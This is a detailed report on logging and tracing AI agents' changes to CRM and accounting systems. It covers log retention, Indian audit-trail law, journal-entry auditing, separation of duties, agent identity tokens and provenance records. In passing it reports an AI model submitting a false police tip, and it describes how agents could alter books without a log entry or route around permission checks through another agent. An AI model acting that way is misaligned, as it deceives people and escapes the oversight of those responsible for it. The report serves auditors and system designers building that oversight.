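This kind of comparison works only if the logs still exist when someone needs them. WorkOS discovered the activity five days after the first unauthorised access, and Cloudflare learned of the Drift theft 11 days after the thief's first login. Delays can be much longer when nobody is looking for a problem. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had submitted a false tip to a police website. The tip took about two months to detect and report.

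The table shows whether different business systems' logs would still cover the first event after delays this long. It does not describe the logs that WorkOS, Cloudflare or the police had.

| Log and how long it lasts | After 5 days, as at WorkOS | After 11 days, as at Cloudflare | After two months, as with the police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce's free API log, 1 day | Gone | Gone | Gone |
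| NetSuite's AI connector log, 21 days | Available | Available | Gone |
| Salesforce's Event Log Objects, 30 days | Available | Available | Gone |
| Salesforce's paid event log files, 1 year by default | Available | Available | Available |

Salesforce promotes Event Log Objects, a searchable form of its logs, to companies that realise only after an incident that they need detailed logs. Event Log Objects would have helped a company with a delay like Cloudflare's, but not one that waited two months. Customers who pay for both event monitoring and Salesforce's backup product can also export log files from their backups.

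If logs are deleted slightly too soon, they can mislead investigators, because the oldest entries disappear first. If Cloudflare had kept only seven days of logs, its records on 23 August would have included the export on 17 August but not the first login on 12 August. An investigator might have concluded that the incident took a day or two and missed anything the thief had done earlier.

A wrong edit can take longer to notice than a missing database. Suppose an agent changes one customer's payment terms from 30 days to 60, and the company sends an invoice the next day. The customer hasn't paid by day 30, but the accounting system shows nothing overdue because the invoice is now due on day 60. Even if an employee remembers the contract and notices on day 31, NetSuite's connector log will no longer cover the day of the edit.

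Salesforce recommends activity logs, user permissions and backup data as the main sources for investigating an incident. Once the activity logs have expired, permissions can still help show which accounts could have changed the payment terms, provided nobody has altered those permissions since, and a backup can show what the terms were before. Neither can show which of two programs used a shared account.

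The retention problem is harder when two organisations hold different parts of the evidence. The WorkOS investigation needed both the company's logs and the researcher's timestamps. In a case like the false police tip, the website's operator may have a record of the submission while the AI company has one of the agent's session. If the website keeps request logs for 30 days and the AI company keeps sessions for a year, nobody can compare the two after two months.

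## What accounting law and auditing standards require of change records

India requires companies to keep the edit history of their accounts for eight years, far longer than most activity logs are kept. But the text of the rule does not require that history to show who made a change. Auditing standards address this more directly, because they require auditors to find out how entries reach the ledger and who can make them. The standards also distinguish manual entries from automated ones, but an AI agent's entries can have features of both.

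### India's edit-log rule

The rule is part of the Companies (Accounts) Rules, 2014, and applies to financial years starting on or after 1 April 2023. ICAI's *Manner of Books of Account to be Kept in Electronic Mode*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India, reproduces the text. If a company keeps its books in accounting software, the software must:

- record an audit trail of "each and every transaction";
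- create an edit log of "each change made in books of account along with the date";
- ensure that nobody can disable the audit trail.

Mondaq's *Electronic Books Of Accounts In India*, a legal overview from 2026, treats this as current law.

Under a matching rule, auditors in India must report whether the audit trail operated throughout the year and whether anyone tampered with it, according to *Trends in audit trail reporting* (2025) by KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms. Since the second year, they have also had to report whether the company preserved the earlier trail. KPMG notes that other countries encourage audit trails but that India is distinctive in requiring auditors to report on them.

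The date is the only detail of a change that the wording expressly requires. It does not mention a person, an account or a reason. KPMG's description of the trail similarly covers "the date, time and nature of each modification".

The rule could be read more strictly, because accountants usually expect an audit trail to show a user. The Indian institute's implementation guide for auditors includes the user ID among the details that a trail may capture. It also suggests controls to ensure that each individual has their own user ID and does not share it. But the guide is only advice on applying the rule, and a user ID identifies an account without proving who was using it.

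Suppose an AI agent changes the due dates on 2,600 invoices in an Indian company's accounting software. The log could take several forms:

| What the edit log shows | Does it meet the rule's wording? | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its date | Apparently | Nothing about who or what made it |
| The same, with a shared account | Yes, though the guide discourages shared IDs | Which account, but not which executor |
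| The same, with the agent's own account | Yes | The executor, but not the initiator or approver |

A shared account would therefore probably satisfy the rule and still leave the investigator unable to identify the agent.

The rule also covers only the books of account. The hypothetical wholesaler's changes to payment terms were made in the CRM, so they would probably fall outside it. The rule would apply once the accounting system used the new terms in its own records.

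### Gaps in Indian companies' audit trails

KPMG examined audit reports for 93 of India's 100 largest listed companies. It excluded four public sector banks, whose auditors do not have to report on the audit trail, and three companies with different financial years. In the year to March 2025, 55 of the 93 had at least one exception. Seven of those had problems only with preserving the trail. The table shows the problems at the other 48, many of which had more than one.

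| Gap that auditors reported | Companies | How it could affect an investigation of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| No trail for changes by privileged users, such as administrators | 32 | An agent using an administrator's account might leave no entry |
| No trail at database level | 31 | A program that writes directly to the database might bypass the log |
| Other problems, such as a missing or ineffective trail | 16 | The effect depends on the fault |
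| No report from an outside software provider, or one that did not cover the trail | 12 | The auditor might be unable to confirm what the provider logged |
| No trail in the application, or for certain fields or master data | 9 | An agent might change a supplier's details without leaving an entry |

The two most common gaps involve the most powerful kinds of access. An agent that found an accounting database token as powerful as the token in the PocketOS case might be able to change the books without leaving an entry in the edit log.

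Companies made little progress in the second year. Among the 92 that KPMG could compare, the number with exceptions fell from 55 to 54. Three companies fixed all their earlier problems, while two developed new ones. KPMG attributes the slow progress partly to companies' dependence on software suppliers, since closing a gap may require upgrading or replacing the software.

An exception does not mean the accounts are wrong. In 48 of the 55 cases, the exception also affected the auditor's statement on whether the company had kept proper books. But none of the auditors identified a material weakness (a serious flaw in the company's controls over financial reporting). They may have been satisfied that other controls made up for the missing log.

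Auditors need evidence for such a conclusion. TaxGuru reproduces an inspection report that criticises the audit of a company where the edit log was not enabled. The auditors had not documented any compensating controls or assessed the effect of the gap. The inspectors found a similar deficiency in four other audits.

KPMG's categories do not include shared accounts, so some of the 38 companies with clean reports may have been unable to tell an employee's changes from an agent's, even though their audit trails worked.

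Some small companies may also no longer have an auditor to report on their edit logs. In *Audit requirement to be relaxed for smaller cos*, Chitravanshi reported in March 2026 on a bill that would remove the requirement for certain small companies to appoint an auditor. The government had not yet specified which companies, and the bill had gone to a parliamentary committee.

### Logging rules for AI systems

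Rules written for AI require some additional logs but set much shorter retention periods. In November 2026 CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, issued guidelines on AI security audits. They call for companies to keep logs for 180 days and report incidents within six hours, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026).

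An agent's logs, like NetSuite's connector log, could expire before the year-end audit. The Indian financial year starts in April. If a company kept the agent's logs for exactly 180 days, the logs for a change made that month would be gone by the end of October, but the company would have to keep the edit log for about another seven years.

The EU's AI Act also requires logging, but only for high-risk AI systems, which must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The system's provider and the company using it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. In 2026, the EU postponed the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used.

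Those uses include recruitment, marking exams and assessing an individual's creditworthiness. An agent that categorises expenses or corrects phone numbers in a CRM does none of these things. The Act would not normally cover an agent that sets payment terms for companies either. It might cover one that assesses the creditworthiness of sole traders, because they are individuals.

Even for high-risk systems, the Act does not generally require logs to record a name with each change. The only logs it specifically requires to identify the people who verified a result are those of remote biometric identification systems, such as ones that recognise faces in a crowd.

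### How auditors test journal entries

A journal entry records amounts in a company's general ledger, the central record it uses to prepare its financial statements. Auditors test these entries because managers can use them to falsify results, for example by moving an expense into the following year.

The main standard for testing accounting entries at US public companies is *AS 2401*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It directs auditors to learn how the company makes and controls its entries, including who can initiate them and what approvals they need. They then ask staff about unusual activity, select entries to test and examine the supporting documents.

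Many other countries use standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Its *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025) sets similar tests and also requires evidence that the auditor has a complete list of entries. The revised standard applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. For a company whose financial year is the calendar year, it will first apply to the audit of its 2027 accounts.

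Both standards tell auditors to concentrate on the end of the period and consider testing entries from the rest of the year. They also list common characteristics of fraudulent entries:

- use of unrelated or seldom-used accounts;
- authors who do not usually make journal entries;
- late entries with little or no explanation;
- missing account numbers;
- round numbers or repeated final digits.

Auditors scrutinize manual entries more closely than automated ones because a person can choose almost any account and amount. The IAASB counts manual adjustments made after the books close, with little explanation, among the entries most open to abuse by management. A routine automated entry, such as the posting of a day's sales, normally follows a fixed procedure that the company can control and the auditor can test.

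Automation does not remove the risk of fraud. According to the revised standard, a manager may change the amounts that software posts automatically and leave little or no visible evidence. The standard also lists switched-off audit logs as a possible sign of fraud, but a log may be missing only because the software does not support it, as in the Indian figures.

In the January 2025 *Audit Focus*, PCAOB staff reported that they were still finding a large number of deficiencies in auditors' testing of journal entries. Entries made by AI agents add to a task that audit firms already find difficult.

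### Automated entries that require judgement

The standards distinguish manual entries from automated ones. They also distinguish standard entries, which record recurring transactions such as monthly sales, from nonstandard entries, which record unusual transactions or adjustments. In many companies the two distinctions have largely matched, because software posted the recurring entries and people made the unusual ones.

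An AI agent can make an automated entry that is also nonstandard. Suppose it reads a supplier's email on 30 December, decides that $9,000 of consulting work belongs in that year's accounts, and posts an accrual, which records the expense before the bill arrives. Software made the entry, but it involved a judgement about a single year-end transaction. An auditor would have good reason to examine the same entry if an employee had made it.

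The appendix to the revised ISA 240 states that nonstandard entries may be automated or manual. It also notes that using AI to "calculate and initiate accounting entries" may increase the risk of misstatement, and suggests adding specialists to the audit team. Neither standard requires an auditor to treat the agent's accrual as routine just because software posted it.

The trouble more likely comes from how an auditor selects entries. Suppose a company makes 60,000 entries in December. Employees make 600 by hand, an AI agent makes 400 that require judgement, and ordinary software makes the other 59,000. The agent and the ordinary software share an integration account, and the ledger labels all their entries "automated". An auditor who selects only manual entries will miss the agent's 400.

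Searching for entries by users who rarely make them would not help either, because the integration account makes thousands every day. The auditor might still find some of the agent's entries by searching for round numbers or seldom-used accounts. Searching for entries without explanations may be less useful than before, since an agent can write a plausible description for every entry.

The auditor also needs a larger sample. If a script follows a fixed rule that puts office rent in the wrong account, every rent entry will be wrong, so testing one will reveal the mistake. An agent may handle most entries correctly and misjudge a few. If a proportion e of its entries are wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one mistake is approximately

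1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 5% of an AI agent's entries are wrong, an auditor who tests one entry has a 5% chance of finding a mistake and would have to test 59 for a 95% chance. The agent's behaviour may also change during the year if someone edits its instructions or switches it to another model, so the sample should include entries from before and after each such change.

To draw that sample, the auditor must separate the agent's 400 entries from the other 59,000. A separate account for the agent would be enough, as would the AI-only role that a company can create in NetSuite.

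### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a process among people so that no one person can both commit a fraud and hide it. The IAASB warns that a person has an opportunity for fraud when they have custody of assets and both approve and record transactions involving them. A common safeguard is to have one employee enter a supplier's bill and another approve the payment.

In the US, the Securities Exchange Act requires public companies to have accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting each year. Separation of duties is one of the main controls companies use to comply, though these provisions do not specifically require it.

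Accounting software can enforce this separation by refusing to let an account approve a bill that the same account entered. The check works when each account belongs to one person. With an AI agent, the result depends on whose access it uses:

| What happens | Accounts in the log | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| One employee tells the agent to enter and approve a bill | The shared account for both steps | The software correctly blocks the approval |
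| One employee tells the agent to enter a bill, and another reviews it and tells the agent to approve it | The shared account for both steps | The software blocks a legitimate approval |
| The agent enters a bill on a bookkeeper's behalf and approves it on a manager's behalf, but the manager never sees it | The bookkeeper, then the manager | The software allows an approval that nobody reviewed |

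If the software keeps blocking legitimate approvals, the company may exempt the shared account from the check. One employee could then ask the agent to enter a false bill and, a minute later, to approve the payment. The log would look the same as if two employees had made the requests.

The third case shows that separate names are not always enough. The agent has delegated access from two people, so the log contains two names even though the agent carried out both steps. The company can prevent this by letting the agent enter bills but never approve them, whichever employee it is working for.

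People also get around these controls without AI. *Efficient journals testing*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), advises auditors to find out what really happens in a finance department. One question it suggests is whether the finance director ever asks to use an assistant's login to post a quick entry. Auditors can similarly ask who can give an AI agent a task and which accounts the agent can use.

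### Approval by a named person

A finance director could reasonably argue that existing controls are sufficient if a named person approves every entry an agent prepares. Companies already rely on junior staff and outside bookkeepers, who also make mistakes, to prepare entries. The approver is responsible for the entry, whoever prepared it. A manager can check the $9,000 accrual against the supplier's email and the contract in a few minutes, as they would if a bookkeeper had prepared it.

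This argument is good when the approver has time to check each entry, but it is less convincing for the agent's 400 entries in December. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take 20 hours. If the manager spent only half an hour, each entry would get an average of 4.5 seconds, and the approvals would be poor evidence that the entries were correct. ICAEW also tells auditors to ask whether the financial controller signs off entries in a hurry without properly checking them.

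A finance director might have a manager review every large or unusual entry and only a sample of the rest. This is a sensible use of the manager's time if the log shows which entries the manager reviewed individually. It should do the same for a bookkeeper who accepts suggestions in bulk.

The approver's name is also of limited use when the company has to correct a mistake. Suppose the manager discovers that the agent misread a contract and recorded an expense in the wrong year. The agent may have misread similar contracts, so the manager needs to find its other entries. A search by approver would return everything the manager approved, including hundreds of entries prepared by bookkeepers. To find the agent's entries, the manager needs a record of which ones the agent prepared.

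## GitHub, Datadog and Snowflake: logs that name both the agent and the person

GitHub, Datadog and Snowflake keep logs with separate fields for an AI agent and the person it worked for. GitHub stores software code, Datadog monitors computer systems, and Snowflake stores company data for analysis. None of them is a CRM or an accounting system, but they show that a log can record both who made a change and who initiated it. The change histories in Salesforce and NetSuite have room for only one user.

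### GitHub: a flag, a session and a person

GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes four fields and gives an example value for each. Together, the values represent an event in which an agent opens a pull request, a proposed code change that other people can review.

| Field | Example value | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| action | pull_request.create | What happened |
| actor_is_agent | true | The executor was an AI agent |
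| agent_session_id | 012345a6-b7c8-9012-de3f-45gh678i9012 | Which session the event came from |
| user | octocat | The initiator |

The session identifier can serve as a run identifier. If an agent opens 12 pull requests in one session and one is faulty, an investigator can use the session identifier to find the other 11. The identifier appears only on events that come from an agent session, so searching for it may miss other agent activity.

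Administrators find these events by searching for the actor "Copilot", GitHub's AI assistant. The search covers the last 180 days. It may not find another company's agent if it uses a developer's token.

### Datadog: the delegator and the mode

When one of Datadog's agents acts for an employee, Datadog puts the agent's details in the user field and the employee's in a "delegator" field. A third field holds the mode. Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* defines "interactive" as meaning that a user was present and approved the action, and "autonomous" as meaning that a system trigger started it with no user involved. Two invented events show the difference:

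| Field | An employee asks Bits Chat to change an alert | Bits Security Analyst responds to a threat |
|---|---|---|
| @usr.name | Bits Chat | Bits Security Analyst |
| @delegator.name | Dana Smith | Empty |
| @evt.actor.mode | interactive | autonomous |

In the second event, the mode shows that the delegator field is empty because no employee took part. In the first event, it shows that Dana Smith approved the change as well as requesting it, but not how carefully Smith checked it.

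Datadog fills in these fields when the employee uses Bits Chat on its own page, but not yet when they use the smaller chat panel that opens inside other pages. It also doesn't fill them in for agents that customers create with its Bits Agent Builder. Agents from other companies, and those that customers write themselves, look the same as any other program using a key or token, although a separate field shows when they connect through Datadog's MCP server.

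### Snowflake: the type of agent behind a query

Snowflake's query history has a column called agent_type. Snowflake's *Agent identity* explains how the column's value depends on how the agent connects. The table applies those rules to a case where a finance employee changes a customer's payment terms in a Snowflake database.

| How the change reaches Snowflake | User | agent_type |
|---|---|---|
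| The employee types the query | finance-employee | NULL (empty) |
| A Cortex Agent, built in Snowflake, acts for the employee | finance-employee | CORTEX_AGENT |
| An outside agent acts for the employee through a connection that an administrator has marked as agentic | finance-employee | EXTERNAL_AGENT |
| The same outside agent uses only the employee's programmatic access token | finance-employee | NULL (empty) |
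| An outside agent works under its own account | records-agent | EXTERNAL_AGENT |

An empty value is therefore weak evidence that the employee typed the query, because an outside agent using the employee's token would leave the same entry. Snowflake also uses the agent mark to hide sensitive columns from agents and limit what they can do. If nobody marks an agent's connection, the agent can avoid those limits as well as go unidentified in the log.

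The value EXTERNAL_AGENT doesn't identify which outside agent ran the query. The agents_info column in Snowflake's separate access history lists the agents involved in order, starting with the one closest to the data, and can include each agent's type, identifier and name.

### Finding the person in the log

When an agent acts for someone, GitHub's "user" is the person, while Datadog's "usr" is the agent. A company that collects both logs in one place could easily mistake the agent for the person, or the reverse.

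SecureAuth sells software that controls and logs agents' use of tools. Its log always lists the agent as the actor for a tool call and lists the person elsewhere in the entry. SecureAuth's *Investigate agent activity* warns that a search rule based on the actor "will blame Claude Code rather than the person whose access it used".

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and miss changes an agent made on a person's behalf. Suppose Dana Smith changes five alerts by hand and asks Bits Chat to change 40 more. A search for Smith in Datadog's user field finds only the five. To find all 45, the investigator has to search the user and delegator fields together, as Datadog recommends.

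Employees who use the Amazon Web Services (AWS) FinOps Agent, a tool for managing cloud costs, share one role in the web application. According to AWS's *Monitoring and observability*, each session has a "sourceIdentity" field with the employee's identifier, which AWS includes when the agent calls other AWS services. An administrator has to permit this in the role's settings. With such a field, the invented wholesaler could have kept its shared account and still known which employee started the agent.

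### A token with two names

A log can name both the agent and the person only if the system receives both names. One way to send them is OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693), an internet standard. It extends OAuth, the framework many services use to issue access tokens.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe how a program can trade one token for another. Suppose the wholesaler's employee in finance asks an agent to update a customer's payment terms:

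1. The employee logs in, and the agent receives a token that represents the employee.
2. The agent also has a token that represents itself.
3. The agent sends both to the authorization server, which issues tokens, and asks for a token to use with the CRM.
4. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this employee. The employee's token can contain a "may_act" field that names the permitted agent.
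5. The server issues a new token, and the agent presents it to the CRM with the edit.

The new token could contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "crm",
  "scope": "customers.update",
  "sub": "finance-employee",
  "act": {
    "sub": "records-agent"
  }
}
```

The first three lines give the issuer, the system that should accept the token, and the permission it grants. The "sub" (subject) claim identifies the employee, and the "act" (actor) claim identifies the agent. Issuers normally sign these tokens so that the CRM can detect alterations, which makes the agent's name much better evidence than the self-reported client name in an MCP request.

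The CRM still has to copy both names into its change history. If the history has only one user column, one of the names will be lost. An investigator can't rely on finding the original token later, because it may last only an hour, and current security advice is to log an identifier for a token instead of the token itself.

Now suppose the employee asks a finance assistant, which passes the job to the records agent. The records agent exchanges the token it received for one that includes both agents:

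```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "crm",
  "scope": "customers.update",
  "sub": "finance-employee",
  "act": {
    "sub": "records-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "finance-assistant"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" names the agent making the edit, and the inner one names the agent before it. If the records agent changes the wrong customers, the investigator knows to check whether the finance assistant gave it the wrong list.

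The inner name is only for information, and Jones and colleagues forbid the CRM to use earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request. If the company had barred the finance assistant from changing payment terms, it might therefore get the records agent to change them. The log could reveal this afterwards, but the CRM's permission check would not prevent it. The authorization server could prevent it by refusing to issue the token.

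The names can also be lost at the last step. Ping Identity, which sells identity software, describes a similar exchange that ends at an MCP server. The server then typically connects to the target system with a key, a token or a service account. If it connects as "crm-integration", the CRM will record only that name, even though the server received the names of the employee and both agents.

### Delegation and impersonation

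The token above uses delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity while using some of the employee's rights. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the token has the employee as its subject and no "act" claim, so the agent is "indistinguishable" from the employee to the CRM.

An agent that sends the server only the employee's token can get only an impersonation token, which doesn't identify the agent. Sending the agent's own token as well makes delegation possible, but the server's settings determine whether the new token includes the agent.

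When an agent impersonates an employee, the CRM records the employee's name for changes made by either of them. The name helps rule out other employees, but it doesn't help determine whether this employee or the agent made the change. In the wholesaler's case, the shared account's name likewise didn't help distinguish between any of the suspects.

Microsoft uses "impersonation" in Dataverse for a feature that leaves both accounts in the audit trail, which is closer to what the OAuth standard calls delegation. Because the term's meaning varies, a company choosing software should ask to see a sample log entry instead of asking whether agents impersonate users.

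### Proposals for agent identity

Token exchange was not designed specifically for AI agents. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed extending OAuth so that an outside service can verify three things: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action. Their design uses three tokens:

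- The user's ID token identifies the person.
- The agent's ID token identifies the agent, and can also describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token links the other two and sets out what the agent may do and for how long. The person signs it, and it can include a summary of the agent's goal.

South and colleagues give the example of a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal as a physician. The portal gives it a patient's full records, including a video it can't process, and the physician overlooks the agent's warning that it didn't use everything. If the token had described this limitation, the portal could have requested human review of the video. In accounting, a similar description could help explain why an agent ignored a scanned invoice.

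They also suggest that a person could write permissions in ordinary language, have a language model turn them into formal rules, and check the rules before the agent starts. If the wholesaler's employee had approved a rule covering only the 1,400 customers with new terms, the CRM could have blocked the other 2,600 edits. The saved rule would also show what the employee had authorised. The paper is a design proposal and leaves open how reliably a model would translate such instructions.

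Standards bodies have not settled on one format. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends putting the person in "sub" but the agent in "client_id", an existing field for the program that requested the token. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and other internet standards. According to the IETF's page for the draft, a working group has adopted it and is continuing it under a new name.

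*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing standards don't provide a consistent way to represent actors in different types of token. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate "delegation_chain" field that lets a system verify each step between agents. These are individual proposals, so a software company that adopts one now may have to change its logs later.

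Kasselman and colleagues also say an agent's audit log should record at least the agent, the person or system it acted for, the resource, the action, the time, an identifier that links related events, and whether the system allowed the request. The list does not include old and new values or a human approver, so a CRM would still need its ordinary change history.

NIST is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked companies how to identify agents and link their actions to a person's authorisation. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session description. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the responses, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*,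 was still inviting comments in November 2026. The centre plans to demonstrate working systems and publish a practical guide.

NIST's *Back to the Future* advises companies to give agents their own identifiers and credentials, linked to the person or system operating each agent. It calls sharing credentials a bad idea "in all contexts".

### Objections to separate agent identities

A token shows what the agent had permission to do, but not why it did it. The finance employee's token would be the same whether the employee had asked for changes to three customers or 4,000. AWS's activity log has a similar limit, because the FinOps Agent's reasoning, tool calls and conversations go into a separate internal journal.

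A run identifier can connect the two kinds of record. *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, by the login software vendor Auth0, recommends using the same identifier in the approval request, the agent's logs and the calls to outside systems. An investigator could then trace a changed record to the conversation behind it, provided the business using the agent has kept both.

The "act" claim doesn't identify an approver either. Auth0 describes an approval process for sensitive actions. The agent's software requests permission from the authorization server, which sends a request to the employee's phone. The agent receives a token only if the employee agrees, and the server can log the approval, refusal or lack of response. Kasselman and colleagues likewise require a link between an employee's click in the agent's window and a verifiable grant from the server.

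Too many approval requests would weaken this evidence. NIST warns that people who get constant prompts start clicking "allow" without thinking. A company could reserve phone approvals for actions such as changing more than 100 customer records at once, and let the agent correct a postcode without asking.

An agent is harder to tell apart from an employee when it operates a web browser in which the employee has already logged in to the CRM. The CRM receives clicks and form entries from the employee's session, but no token with an "act" claim. NIST describes a similar problem with agents that run under an employee's account on the employee's own computer.

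Auth0's *Session Delegation* partly solves this. It can start a separate browser session for an agent, record the agent as the actor, and issue tokens with an "act" claim. It supports only one actor, so it can't record the finance assistant behind the records agent. It also works only if the agent starts such a session, and an agent can instead take over a browser window that is already open. The company would have to block such takeovers or keep a log on the employee's computer.

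Separate identities also create administrative work. If 200 employees each start five agents a day and every agent gets its own account, the company creates 1,000 accounts a day, or 250,000 over 250 working days. Someone has to be responsible for each account and close it afterwards. If the software supplier charges per user account, the cost could be far too high.

The company doesn't need that many accounts, because it can give the records agent one lasting identity and each task a different run identifier. Kasselman and colleagues recommend stable identifiers for agents, with short-lived credentials that software issues and renews automatically. Under delegated access, the token can also include the agent's name while the employee's account supplies the rights, so the agent may not need a paid account in the CRM.

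For retiring agents, Booth and colleagues suggest SCIM, an existing standard for creating, updating and removing identities across several systems. For agents that several people share, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a method called VERA, which can cancel one person's delegation without cutting off everyone else's. If the finance employee leaves, the agent can keep working for sales. The company should keep the names of retired agents so that investigators can still look up old identifiers.

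### The wholesaler's log with separate fields

Suppose the wholesaler's CRM had recorded these fields when the nightly script correctly changed 1,400 customers' payment terms and the agent wrongly changed 2,600:

| Changes | Executor | Acting for | Run identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | terms-script | Nobody | run-881 |
| 2,600 | records-agent | finance-employee | run-882 |

The administrator can undo run-882 without touching the script's correct changes, and now also knows which employee to ask about the instruction.

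Datadog's two modes would not quite fit this case. The employee delegated the task to the agent but was probably asleep when the changes began at 02:10. A third mode for scheduled tasks would make this clear. The log would also need a separate approval event to show whether a sales manager had accepted the changes.

The new fields do affect the odds. In the earlier calculation, the administrator started with a 10% probability that the employee in finance had started the agent. Suppose this cause would always produce a row with both names, while any other cause would do so only once in 1,000 times. After reading the row, the probability is

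0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.001) ≈ 99%

This depends on employees using their own connections. Suppose the employee in sales, who had a 15% probability at the start, used the finance employee's connection half the time. The same row would then give

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.001) ≈ 57%

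## The Agent Audit Trail draft: provenance fields and tamper-evident records

Separate fields for the agent, its run and the employee would not show what the employee asked for or what the agent read. That requires provenance metadata, data attached to a change that records what produced it: the agent and its version, the instruction, the inputs and any approval. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format for logging what AI agents do. The format also makes the log tamper-evident, meaning later alterations to an entry can be detected.

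The proposal is an individual internet draft, a working document that one person submitted to the IETF. According to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts*, anyone can write one, and drafts have "no formal status". A draft may gain standing if a working group adopts it or the IETF approves it for publication. Version 01 of Sharif's draft, dated 19 August 2026, expires in February 2027. Its first page is labelled "Standards Track", but that is the status Sharif hopes it will reach, so companies should not treat it as an adopted standard.

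The IETF has no working group on agent audit trails. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session to form one and listed a data model for audit records as part of what was still missing. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

### The twelve mandatory fields

Every entry in Sharif's format must have twelve fields:

| Field | Contents | What an investigator learns |
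|---|---|---|
| record_id | A unique identifier for the entry | Which entry to open, if the CRM stores the identifier too |
| timestamp | The time of the event | When the agent acted |
| agent_id | An identifier for the agent | The executor |
| agent_version | The version of the agent's software | Whether the software had changed since an earlier task |
| session_id | An identifier shared by all entries in a session | Which other actions belong to the same run |
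| action_type | One of seven types, such as a tool call or a decision | What kind of step this was |
| action_detail | Details that depend on the type, such as the tool's name | Which tool the agent used |
| outcome | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated | Whether the step worked or a rule blocked it |
| trust_level | A grade from L0 to L4 for how well the agent's identity has been verified | How far to rely on agent_id |
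| record_phase | Before, during or after the action | Whether the entry is supposed to predate the action |
| parent_record_id | The identifier of the previous entry | The order of the steps |
| prev_hash | A code calculated from the previous entry | Whether someone has altered that entry |

None of these fields is for the initiator, the approver, the changed record, or the old and new values. A log could therefore meet the draft's requirements and still leave three of the four questions from the wholesaler's case unanswered. An optional field covers a person who intervenes in or overrides an action, but ordinary approvals have no field of their own. Companies can add their own details to action_detail.

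The version number also doesn't reflect every change, because an employee can edit an agent's instructions without installing new software. Sharif recommends that the first entry of each session include a code calculated from the agent's configuration. A different code in a later session would show that the settings had changed, but not how.

Sharif added the record_phase field in August because a log written only after the event cannot prove that anyone checked permission first. For AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, the draft requires one log entry before any change to outside data and another after it. The wholesaler's agent would probably not be classed as high-risk, so the company could choose whether to write both entries.

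### From a customer's email to a change in the CRM

Suppose one of the wholesaler's customers writes, "Could we move to 60 days from January?" An AI agent reads the email, mistakes the question for an agreement, and prepares to change the customer's payment terms from 30 days to 60. A sales manager sees the two values, but not the email, and approves. A useful provenance record would contain the following:

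| Fact | Entry | Place in the draft's format |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the change | 12 November 2026, 14:03:07 | Mandatory field |
| Agent and version | records-agent, 2.4.0 | Mandatory fields |
| Run identifier | run-914 | Mandatory field, though in a longer format |
| Initiator | finance-employee | No field |
| Instruction | "Enter payment terms that customers have agreed by email" | Only as a code calculated from the text |
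| Inputs read | Email 5531; customer 10482's record | Only as a code |
| Changed item | Customer 10482, payment terms | No field |
| Old and new values | 30 days, 60 days | The new value only as a code; no field for the old one |
| Approval | sales-manager, 14:02:51, after seeing both values but not the email | No field for an ordinary approval |

With this record, an investigator can open the email and see that the customer had only asked a question. The instruction was reasonable, so the employee in finance is not at fault. The last row shows how a manager who looked at the change still missed the mistake.

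The CRM doesn't have to store all of this. It needs one extra column in its change history for the provenance record's record_id, here shortened to rec-7731:

| Time | Record | Field | Old value | New value | Changed by | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03:07 | Customer 10482 | Payment terms | 30 days | 60 days | crm-integration | rec-7731 |

An investigator can now trace the row to the email even though the agent used the shared account. Unlike the run identifier, rec-7731 identifies this particular change.

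The identifier has to exist before the CRM saves the row, so the order of the steps matters. Suppose the agent's requests pass through a gateway, a separate program that checks and logs them:

1. The gateway writes an entry, rec-7731, recording that it has allowed the change.
2. It sends the new payment terms to the CRM together with that identifier.
3. The CRM saves the change and copies the identifier into its history.
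4. The gateway writes a second entry with the result, which refers back to rec-7731.

If the connection fails after the second step, the log will contain the permission for the change but not its result. The investigator can search the CRM for rec-7731 to find out whether the change went through.

The accounting system should copy the identifier too. When it applies the 60-day payment term to the customer's next invoice, its history may show only that the program that synchronises the two systems set the due date. If that history row also contains rec-7731, an accountant can trace the due date back to the email.

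If the CRM can't hold an extra column, the company can put the customer's number and the field in the provenance record, much as Pingili's Salesforce design links each log entry to a case. The investigator may then have to use timestamps to choose between several entries for the same customer.

### The same change in W3C PROV

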